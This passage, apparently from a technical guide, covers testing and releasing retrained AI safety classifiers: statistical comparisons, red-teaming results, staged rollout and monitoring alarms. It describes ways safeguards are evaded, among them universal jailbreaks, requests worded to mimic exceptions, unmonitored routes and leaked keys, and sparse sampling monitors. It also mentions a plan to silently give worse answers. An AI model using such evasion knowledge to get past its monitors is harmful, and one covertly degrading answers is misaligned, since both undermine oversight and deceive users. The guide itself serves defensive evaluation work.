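Suppose 200 of the 2,000 prompts are requests for help with malware. The old version catches 190 of them and the new version only 162.

| Prompts | Number | Old version catches | New version catches | Lost | Gained | Change in recall | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 200 | 190 | 162 | 30 | 2 | −14.0 points | −18.4 points |
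| All others | 1,800 | 1,710 | 1,742 | 6 | 38 | +1.8 points | +1.2 points |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,904 | 36 | 40 | +0.2 points | −0.5 points |

Misses on malware have almost quadrupled, from 10 to 38, but small gains in every other category hide the increase in the total. This should block the release regardless of the total. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as 30 losses to 2 gains would occur about once in four million tests, so chance is not a reasonable explanation.

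Results on harmless prompts need the same breakdown. Suppose both versions flag 1,000 of 100,000 harmless prompts, including 2,000 questions from nurses about drug doses. The old version flags 40 of the nurses' questions and the new one flags 160. The overall false-positive rate stays at 1%, but nurses asking these questions get four times as many refusals. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that limits on serious failures should hold for each affected group, not only on average. Their paper is conceptual and includes no classifier tests, but the example above supports the principle.

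### Why finding no difference or no miss proves little

A p-value of 0.65 does not show that two classifiers are equivalent, because a small test can easily miss a large difference. If a developer uses only 100 harmful prompts, and the new version misses 6 that the old one caught but catches 2 that the old one missed, recall falls from, say, 95% to 91%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the fall is not statistically significant, but the lower bound for the change is about −8.6 points. A rule that releases any version without a significant loss would release this one, and would give the developer a reason to test on fewer prompts. A non-inferiority test encourages larger tests, because using fewer prompts makes it harder to pass.

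Statistical significance can also mislead in large tests. With a million prompts, a drop of 0.05 percentage points could be highly significant and still too small to matter.

A developer needs to test 299 harmful prompts without a miss to claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The earlier rule (3 divided by the number of prompts) approximates this calculation and gives 300. If there is one miss, the required number rises to 473. A category with only 50 prompts can't support a strong claim, since even a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%.

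Even then, the claim covers only prompts like those in the test, not the exceptions that attackers look for.

### Testing many slices

Testing more slices produces more false alarms by chance. If a developer tests 40 separate slices, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged classifier will produce two false alarms on average, and at least one in 87% of comparisons.

The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a slice counts as significantly worse only if its p-value is at most 0.00125. This makes real losses hard to detect in small slices. In a slice of 200 prompts, a one-sided test would reach significance only if the new version got at least ten prompts wrong that the old version got right, a fall of five points, even if it got none right that the old version got wrong.

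Testing in two stages limits false alarms with less loss of statistical power. The developer tests all 40 slices at the ordinary 5% limit, then collects fresh prompts for each slice that raises an alarm and retests only those slices. About two false alarms would reach the second stage, and each has only a 5% chance of recurring on fresh prompts, whereas repeating the test on the old prompts would reproduce it. A real loss will usually show up again if the new set is large enough.

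Requiring every slice to pass a non-inferiority test creates the opposite problem. A slice of 200 prompts is too small for a one-point margin, because at a churn of 3.8% the lower bound lies about 2.3 points below the measured change. Even with a five-point margin, a classifier with unchanged recall would fail in at least one of 40 such slices more than half the time. It is more practical to name a few protected categories in advance, such as biological weapons and child abuse, and collect enough prompts to test each one properly. With ten protected categories, a five-point margin and a churn of 3.8%, about 300 prompts per category would give a classifier with unchanged recall a 95% chance of passing all ten tests.

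### Faults in the test set

The calculations so far assume that the labels are correct. Sandoval and Topcu compared a language model's labels with human labels on two publicly available safety datasets and found 92% and 93% agreement. A developer who relies on such labels would be trying to detect changes of a fraction of a percentage point in data where the model and people disagree on 7–8% of the examples.

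Label errors can make the better classifier look worse. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 prompts labeled "harmful" are really harmless. If the old version wrongly flags 30 of them and the new version only 10, the new version appears to miss 20 more harmful prompts. This lowers its measured recall by one percentage point relative to the old version, even though it classified 20 more prompts correctly.

Fixing this takes less work than relabelling the whole set, because only prompts on which the two versions disagree can affect the difference in the number caught. When the versions agree on a prompt, they get the same credit for it whether or not the label is correct. In the worked example, checking 76 labels is enough to repair almost all of the comparison. The reviewers should not know which version flagged which prompt, since they might otherwise favour the new one.

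Some disputes over labels are about what the policy should allow. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a system at Uber that keeps customer-facing AI agents to their intended tasks. In testing, it blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. The overall false-positive rate was 3.6% if these messages were labeled as ones to block and 17.1% if they were labeled as ones to allow, even though the system's decisions were the same. Old and new results are therefore comparable only if the same rules produced the labels.

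Near-duplicates make a test look larger than it is. If an automated tool wrote ten variants of each of 200 attacks, the 2,000 prompts provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent prompts would, because a classifier that misses one variant will probably miss others. For groups of m prompts whose changes in outcome between the old and new classifiers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the result grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The lower bound in the worked example would then drop from −0.5 to −1.5 points, and the new version would fail.

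A developer who knows which prompts belong together can account for this by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the change in recall each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the measured change is when related prompts are taken into account. Related prompts also weaken the rule of 299 prompts, because 299 variants of ten attacks provide an amount of evidence much closer to that of ten independent tests than 299.

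Leaked test prompts favour the new version, since the old one never trained on them. If 100 of the 2,000 prompts have leaked and the new version has learned them all, it may gain about five catches, or a quarter of a percentage point. The developer should therefore report the comparison with and without the suspect prompts. Pal and colleagues guard against leaks with the kind of strict split recommended earlier, which keeps related conversations and variants from one attack campaign together.

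Even a clean test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Cormier and colleagues point out that testing many candidates on the same set makes it hard to avoid chance improvements. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates that are all exactly as good as the old version, any two of which disagree on 3.8% of harmful prompts, and tests them all on the same 2,000 harmful prompts. The best candidate will appear to beat the old version by about 0.6 percentage points on average. To avoid this error, the developer can choose among candidates on one set, then test only the winner on another.

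### Published acceptance rules

An acceptance rule states in advance which results allow a new version to go live. The few published examples differ most in how they account for random variation in test results.

*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a document classifier from the software company FlowX.AI that retrains itself. The operator names critical classes, and any fall in F1 on one of them blocks the new version. A fall on a fixed test set that is never used in training also blocks it. If the operator names no critical classes, any successfully trained version passes the first check.

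The researchers tested the rule on news topics, with business news as the critical class. Two improved versions passed. A version trained on deliberately mislabelled data failed, after its F1 fell from 0.609 to 0.345. Almost any rule would have caught a fall that large. Small changes are harder to judge, and the rule makes no allowance for sampling error. A new version that is as good as the old one will score slightly lower about half the time. With five critical classes and independent errors, it would pass all five checks only about 3% of the time. The rule also becomes stricter over time, because when a version passes by luck, the next one has to match its inflated score.

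Sandoval and Topcu use fixed tolerances instead. Their system leaves the safety classifier unchanged and adds a small model that corrects its likely mistakes. When traffic changes, the system retrains the small model. It accepts the update if recall and the false-positive rate, measured on 300 labelled examples, are each at most five points worse than before. It accepted an update in 79 of 100 simulated traffic changes.

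The five-point allowance is similar in size to the standard error of recall in these tests, which was between 3 and 7 points. If the standard error is 5 points, an update with no loss in true recall will fail about 16% of the time, and one that has lost ten points will pass equally often. The system also allows up to four attempts against the same 300 examples, which makes a poor update more likely to pass by luck. Held-out recall improved in only 44 of the 79 accepted updates. Larger test sets or a lower confidence bound would make the rule more reliable but would require more labelling.

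Uber's rule, as Pal and colleagues describe it, focuses on which test data to use. Each update changes a written list of permitted and forbidden requests, not the model's weights. An update must meet preset limits on three sets of examples, one of clear-cut cases, one of attacks and difficult borderline cases, and one sampled from live traffic. Examples that prompted an update can't be used to approve it, and a person reviews every update before it goes live. The paper leaves the acceptable error rates to each application.

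Uber also doesn't count a disagreement with the old version as an error. A stronger language model judges the live examples without seeing the guardrail's decision. Reviewers settle the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and they also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both can make the same mistake.

A developer could combine the best parts of these rules. For the classifier in the worked example, the combined rule might require a lower bound above −1 point overall and above −5 points in each protected category. It might also require matching the false-positive rate on at least 64,000 harmless prompts if the target rate is 0.1%. The rule should specify the test sets and who may grant an exception. The new version would fail this rule because of its malware results, even though it passes the overall test.

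### Reducing churn, and when not to

Developers can also train the new version to agree with the old one more often. This spares users unexplained changes and makes improvements easier to confirm. The number of prompts a non-inferiority test needs is proportional to churn, so reducing churn by 30% reduces that number by 30%.

Cormier and colleagues do this by changing the labels in the training data. Let y be the correct label, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and let f be the old version's score on the same scale. The new version learns to predict

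- αf + (1 − α)y, if the old version classified the example correctly
- εy, if it did not.

In the main experiments, α and ε were both 0.5. If the old version gave a harmful prompt a score of 0.6, the new target is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, which pulls the new version towards the old score. If the old version missed the prompt, the target is 0.5 instead of 1, so the new version is still trained towards the right answer, but less strongly.

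The researchers tried this with three learning algorithms on each of three datasets, none of them about safety. Churn fell by 14% to 46% across the nine combinations, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. With one algorithm, the chance of confirming an improvement from 100 labelled disagreements rose from 42% to 87%, but with another algorithm on the same data, it fell from 42% to 16%. The ratio of gains to losses improved in six combinations and worsened in three, so the method sometimes prevented good changes along with pointless ones.

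Later methods mostly use distillation, which trains the new model on both the correct labels and the old model's scores. One variant, positive-congruent training, gives extra weight to examples that the old model classified correctly. For a safety classifier, this would discourage the new version from missing prompts that the old one caught, while leaving it freer to correct the old one's mistakes. Averaging the scores of classifiers from several training runs also reduces churn, because chance differences partly cancel, but running them all on every prompt takes more compute.

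Low churn is undesirable when the old version's decisions were wrong. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier. The first performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its developers changed the training to make a later version treat such comments more fairly. Training the later version to agree with the first would have preserved some of the bias they were trying to remove.

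The same applies when a developer retrains to stop a new kind of attack or enforce a new policy. Low churn can also help attackers, since a jailbreak that worked on the old version is more likely to work on a new one that makes similar decisions. Abbas and colleagues therefore treat churn as a way to find decisions that need inspection, not as a failure in itself.

A developer can apply churn reduction, which keeps new scores close to old ones, only to the categories that should stay the same. If the purpose of retraining is to catch more requests about self-harm, the developer would exclude self-harm examples from churn reduction and expect many of those decisions to change. Unexpectedly high churn on fraud or malware would then be a reason to read the changed decisions in those categories before release.

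## Repeating adversarial tests and releasing the classifier in stages

A retrained classifier that passes the paired comparison handles stored prompts about as well as the old one. The developer still has to find out how well it resists people trying to evade it and how it behaves on live traffic.

### Why a test set can't replace an attacker

Attackers keep trying new prompts until one works, so a classifier with a high catch rate on a test set may not stop them. If it catches 99.5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92). Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a method that works on one question often works on others.

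Cunningham and colleagues came to a similar view after building several generations of classifiers at Anthropic. They warn that a developer who relies only on synthetic tests can overfit the classifier to a limited set of cases, and they also recommend regular red-teaming by people.

### Replaying old attacks and looking for new ones

The developer should first replay the recorded attacks. If the protected model has changed too, the developer should score the stored exchanges as they are, then send the stored prompts to the current model and score its new answers. Any attack that the old classifier stopped but the new one lets through is a reason to hold the release.

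Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training, the strict split recommended earlier. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against their best probe. They counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, which they note may understate the success rate. They also truncated exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the result does not cover longer conversations.

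However, the red-teamers had written those prompts to beat other classifiers, and nobody had yet tried to beat the probe. To look for new weaknesses, the developer has to give red-teamers access to the release candidate and let them adapt to its responses.

To test the old and new versions with equal effort, the developer can randomly assign red-teamers to one or the other without telling them which. The red-teamers should attack the complete system, because Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks even when the classifier is sound.

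### What 1,700 hours of red-teaming established

Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) compares four systems. The first is Anthropic's rebuild of its earlier design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The second is an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. The third is a cascade of two exchange classifiers, and the fourth uses a probe as the first stage of the cascade.

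Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on at least six of the eight. It worked on a question if the answer scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% range for that rate |
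|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The paper gives the counts and rates but not the ranges, which can be calculated from the counts if discoveries are independent. The ranges overlap heavily. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, a split of 13 to 1 or better in the last system's favour would still occur about 15% of the time, because the last system received far fewer queries. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a difference that large from the first system would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The counts are therefore reasonable evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, but they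 aren't enough to rank the three.

Anthropic also changed the rules between campaigns. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with grading rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000 while paying less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The practice material probably made participants more effective, but the lower rewards for partial success may have reduced the number of attacks submitted. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

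Even the number of queries depends partly on the classifier. The researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier pushes more users over that limit, which adds queries to the count and lowers the rate.

The times needed to find a vulnerability are also hard to compare. The only vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours to find, and the paper points out that every other system had a lower minimum. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong.

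The final system received an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody found one for the two-stage cascade during its bounty programme either. According to a footnote, however, expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. So even when a bounty's participants find no universal jailbreak, more skilled attackers may still find one.

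### How far the counts apply to the next version

The 1,736 hours of red-teaming, like any done before retraining, are weaker evidence about the retrained version, but the developer can use them as a baseline for planning the next campaign.

Suppose the developer can run 50,000 queries against the new version, which would take about 440 hours at the same pace. If the new version's vulnerability rate were ten times the rate measured for the final system, the campaign would produce 2.5 discoveries on average and would find nothing about 8% of the time. At twice the measured rate, it would probably find nothing. A short campaign can therefore reveal a serious failure but would probably miss a moderate decline.

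Showing that the new version is better than the earlier design takes more queries. With no discoveries, the developer needs about 160,000 queries to claim with 95% confidence that the discovery rate is below 0.019 per thousand queries. With one discovery, the developer needs about 250,000. The final system had one discovery in 198,000 queries, so it did not meet that standard.

The automated red-teaming described earlier would make campaigns of this size easier and let the developer use the same attacker, with the same budget, against every version. But an attacker that never changes will keep missing the same kinds of weakness, so the developer should still commission some testing by people.

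### The release sequence

The table lists four release stages for a classifier that flags about 0.05% of traffic. The developer also has to test rolling back to the old version before the first stage in which the new one can block anyone.

| Stage | What to measure | Traffic needed | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Flag rate by product, language and server group; share of exchanges scored; delay | At least a week, and 800,000 exchanges to measure the flag rate to within 10% | A flag rate outside limits fixed beforehand, or a route with unscored exchanges |
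| Review of disagreements | Harmful and harmless inputs on which the decision changed | Every disagreement, or several hundred at random in each direction | Newly missed harmful inputs that share a topic, language or method |
| Small share of traffic | Blocks, complaints and repeated attempts, compared with a control group | About 20,000 exchanges to notice a doubled flag rate, or 330,000 to notice a rise of a fifth | A clear rise in wrongful blocks, or an attack that works only on the new version |
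| Full release, in steps | The same figures, plus test prompts on every route | All traffic, with at least a day at each step | Any of the limits above |

The figures for the small share assume a control group large enough for a precise comparison, a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the change. They also assume that exchanges are independent, but one user can cause dozens of flags in an afternoon. Real tests therefore need more traffic, and the developer should count affected users as well as flags.

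### Shadow deployment

A shadow deployment measures the flag rate on the traffic the classifier will face, which stored prompts can't fully replace. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of both the rebuilt earlier design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the rebuilt design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. Differences in the traffic at the time may explain some of this gap, but a developer with only the WildChat result would have expected the same rate from both.

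The final system ran in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The share passed on also needs a limit so that the second stage has enough computing capacity. Doubling that share to 11% would double the second stage's load.

Anthropic compares the 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% reported for its original classifiers in 2025 and describes the change as an 87% drop. The two figures come from different versions, periods and traffic. The rebuilt earlier design is a closer comparison. Its flag rate was 0.073%, so the final system's rate was about a third lower. The final system flagged more than the two-stage cascade (0.036%) but needed about an eighth of the computation.

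A shadow deployment is a limited test because the old version still controls what gets blocked. If the old version stops an answer halfway, the new one doesn't receive the rest, so an exchange it would have flagged a few sentences later looks like a miss. A shadow deployment also doesn't show how people react to the new version's blocks, since the new version doesn't block anything yet.

### Reviewing the disagreements

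Live traffic has no labels, so the developer again labels only the inputs on which the two versions disagree. Suppose both versions score two million exchanges. The old one flags 1,000 and the new one 1,100, with 800 in common. Reviewers read the 500 exchanges that only one version flagged, without knowing which version flagged them.

| | Harmless | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old version flags | 180 | 20 | 200 |
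| Only the new version flags | 285 | 15 | 300 |

The new version raises 105 more false alarms. McNemar's test on the 465 harmless disagreements gives a p-value of about one in a million, so the rise is real. The new version also catches five fewer harmful exchanges, but with only 35 harmful disagreements, the p-value is about 0.4. Two million exchanges are therefore enough to show that false alarms have increased, but too few to show whether the new version misses more harm.

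As noted earlier, labelling only the inputs on which the two versions disagree reveals little about missed harm, because few of those inputs are harmful and none are attacks that both versions miss. The stored harmful prompts and the red-teaming therefore remain the main evidence about it. Extra false alarms, in contrast, produce flags that someone can read.

The developer should still read closely the 20 harmful exchanges that only the old version caught. If they come from 20 users and concern unrelated subjects, they may reflect ordinary churn. If 12 of them use the same approach, the developer has found a weakness that someone is already exploiting and should stop the release, regardless of the p-value.

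### From a small share to full release

In the next stage, the new version starts blocking content. Anthropic took this approach with its nuclear classifier. Axios reported in August 2025 that the classifier first ran on a limited amount of Claude traffic.

The developer should assign each account, rather than each request, to one version of the classifier. If each request went to a random version, an attacker could resend the same prompt until it reached a version that let it through. Attackers can still try both versions by opening several accounts, so it is better to run both only as long as the comparison requires.

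At this stage, the developer can see how blocks affect users. People who are wrongly blocked may complain, rephrase the question or leave. A new version with the same number of false alarms can still do more harm if they now interrupt long pieces of work instead of single questions. The developer can measure this by comparing complaints and abandoned sessions with those in the control group.

If the developer is still unsure whether the new version misses more harm than the old one, it can run both for a time and block an exchange if either version flags it. The combined system misses only what both versions miss. In the example above, it would flag 1,300 exchanges instead of 1,000 or 1,100, and it would need enough computing capacity to run both versions.

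The share of traffic can then grow in steps, perhaps from 1% to 10%, 50% and 100%. Each step should last long enough to include the busiest hours, because some faults appear only under heavy load or with large batches.

### A tested way back

To return to the old version, the developer must restore its weights together with the matching threshold, prompt template, tokenizer and serving software, so it is safest to store them all as a single release. For a probe, that release also includes the old backbone.

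The developer should practise rolling back to the previous version before the new one blocks its first user. In the practice run, the team switches a small group of servers back, measures how long this takes, and rescores the stored prompts. The scores should match those on file except for rounding. Someone on duty also needs the authority to order a rollback without calling a meeting.

If the developer retrained the classifier to stop a new jailbreak, rolling back to the old version will let that jailbreak through again. Before release, the developer should list the attacks that only the new version stops and decide how to block them during a rollback, for example with a separate temporary filter or by keeping both versions running.

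### Checking that the classifier runs on every route

The gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows why full release needs its own check. For eleven months, an internal setting kept the biological classifiers off the company's human-feedback platforms. Outside contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate them. The Next Web reports that most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, and that the February risk report did not address the platforms as a source of risk.

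Anthropic's later search of the transcripts flagged 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from its own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found nothing worse than a few potentially dual-use conversations. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that a gap this long in a safety-critical control, which also stopped its own logging, is a serious incident whatever the outcome. This is fair because the absence of harm depended on who happened to have access.

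An alarm for too few flags could have exposed the gap early. The platforms handled about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the classifiers would have flagged about 200 exchanges a day. The true rate on this traffic is unknown, but even the later review flagged an average of 25 transcripts a week. A week with no flags should have led someone to investigate.

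Such an alarm works only if the list of routes comes from somewhere other than the classifier's logs, because a route that produces no logs would be missing from a dashboard built on them. The developer should take the number of exchanges on each route from the system that serves the model and compare it with the number the classifier scored. The two numbers should be equal, apart from exemptions that someone has approved in writing and given an end date.

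An automated account can run a second check every day by sending the harmful test prompts recommended earlier. These tests should cover types of access key as well as products and platforms. The Next Web describes another incident on the same platforms, in which contractors obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. For about two weeks, they could use it with no biological classifiers blocking their requests.

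Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist. Zvi suggests that when someone claims to have beaten the classifiers, there is a good chance they bypassed them. A developer investigating a reported jailbreak should therefore first check whether the classifier scored the exchange at all, because retraining the classifier won't help if it never ran.

### Adjusting the classifier after release

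Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had unusually strict safeguards because it shares its weights with Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this switch the day after launch. The same question soon received a normal answer, and Anthropic said it was working to reduce such false alarms.

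It's impossible to tell from one question what Anthropic changed or how many of the classifier's other decisions changed too. Raising a threshold, adding an exception or retraining could each have let the protein question through, but these changes have very different effects on security.

In the same week, Anthropic also changed its plan to give worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that seemed aimed at developing rival language models. After researchers protested, it said it would switch those requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Such a change can affect security even if the classifier's decisions stay the same, because a visible notice tells attackers which prompts were flagged. Red-teaming without these notices would underestimate what attackers can do.

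The table gives the re-testing that each kind of adjustment needs.

| Adjustment | Stored prompts | Recorded attacks | Fresh red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Recalculate recall and false-positive rate from stored scores | Check those that score between the old and new thresholds | If an attack reopens or recall falls below its limit |
| Exception for a topic or group | Rescore prompts inside and near the exception | Replay all | Yes, aimed at the exception |
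| Retraining on the false alarms | Full paired comparison | Replay all | As for any retrained version |
| Different response to a flag | Not needed if the decisions are the same | Replay against the new response | If users can now see that a flag occurred |

A higher threshold takes the least work to test. Suppose the classifier catches 1,900 of 2,000 stored harmful prompts, and 12 of the 1,900 score between the old threshold and the proposed one. The change will lower recall from 95.0% to 94.4%, and the developer can read the 12 prompts before deciding. Several small increases can add up to a large one, so the developer should compare each proposed threshold with the one used at launch.

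An exception can be risky even if it affects very few stored prompts, because attackers can learn to make their requests resemble it. For example, they may word harmful requests like the basic biology questions that a rule lets through. The developer can limit this risk by retraining the classifier on varied examples of harmless biology, but retraining takes longer and requires a new comparison.

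After a bad launch, the developer may not have time for weeks of testing. It can make the smallest change that fixes the most common false alarms, replay the recorded attacks the same day, and give the change an expiry date by which the remaining tests must be complete.

### Audits against a more expensive classifier

After release, the developer still has to look for harm in the exchanges that the classifier did not flag. A classifier that uses more compute can do this offline on a sample, since nobody is waiting for the result.

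When harm is rare, a purely random sample contains very few harmful exchanges. Examining all the exchanges that scored just below the threshold, plus a random sample of the rest, is more efficient. Suppose a week's traffic includes 10 million unflagged exchanges, of which 20,000 scored just below the threshold. The expensive classifier checks all 20,000 and finds 40 harmful ones. It also checks 50,000 of the other 9.98 million and finds one.

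The sample covered one in 200 exchanges, so the single harmful exchange found in it represents about 200. This brings the estimate of missed harm to 40 + 200, or 240 exchanges. But finding one harmful exchange is compatible with an average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per sample of this kind, so the true total could be between about 45 and 1,150. Most of the uncertainty comes from exchanges the classifier scored low, so a larger random sample would narrow the range, while checking more exchanges near the threshold would barely affect it.

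Anthropic's 78% figure for Claude's self-assessment, published in October 2026, comes from a comparison of this kind on Fable 5. Business Today adds that the system caught 94% of the high-priority conversations that the more expensive classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The system has operated since June and only marks conversations for review, while other safeguards handle blocking.

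A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking and would also create a lot of work for reviewers. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations yield about 78 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. More than 99% of the flags are false, so a second classifier has to sort them before anyone reads them.

Neither the 78% nor the 94% includes conversations that the expensive classifier missed. Those may be the most important ones, since Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can fail when users deliberately try to bypass it, and the same attempts may fool the expensive classifier. People should therefore label a random sample of the conversations that the expensive classifier checked, both flagged and unflagged. When the developer replaces that classifier, rescoring some old conversations with both versions will show whether a change in the audit results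 comes from the replacement.

Sampling is a good way to estimate rates, but it is poor at catching single events. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating occurred on traffic that one of its internal monitors sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, if a user sends 100 harmful messages, there is an 82% chance that the audit examines none of them.

### Alarms for changes in traffic

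The simplest alarms go off when the flag rate on any route rises above an upper limit, which can indicate a surge in false positives or a clumsy attack, or falls below a lower limit, which can indicate that the classifier has stopped running. These alarms don't detect attacks that the classifier misses, because missed attacks barely affect the flag rate, as the first section showed.

Sandoval and Topcu try to fill this gap without labels. They train two probes on the safety classifier's activations, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones, to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. Their method raises an alert when the number of doubtful verdicts stays above its normal level. Using separate probes also helps with diagnosis, because doubtful "safe" verdicts suggest missed harm and doubtful "unsafe" verdicts suggest false alarms.

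In tests of the alarm on Llama Guard 3, each run introduced a harm category that the probes had not trained on and raised it from zero to 30% of traffic over 19,000 items. Ten categories were tested ten times each, and the alarm sounded in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. About 420 items from the category would have arrived by then. Harmful items that the classifier let through made up 10.5% to 40.9% of the category, so roughly 40 to 170 would already have passed.

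Few services see a single kind of attack reach 11.5% of their traffic. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a determined attacker could work for months without noticeably changing the overall figures. The method is better suited to detecting broad changes, such as a new product that attracts a different kind of user. Running the alarm separately for each customer or group of accounts would make a concentrated attack easier to notice, but it would also produce more false alarms.

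The alarm's probes read the classifier's activations, so the developer has to refit them after every retraining and set new normal levels from traffic that reviewers have checked. If an undetected attack is under way at the time, the new normal levels will include it. Sandoval and Topcu's procedure adds a new harm category to the normal traffic once a repair has passed its tests. If the repair passed by luck, the alarm will treat the classifier's continuing misses as normal, and only an audit or a fresh attack by red-teamers is likely to expose them.
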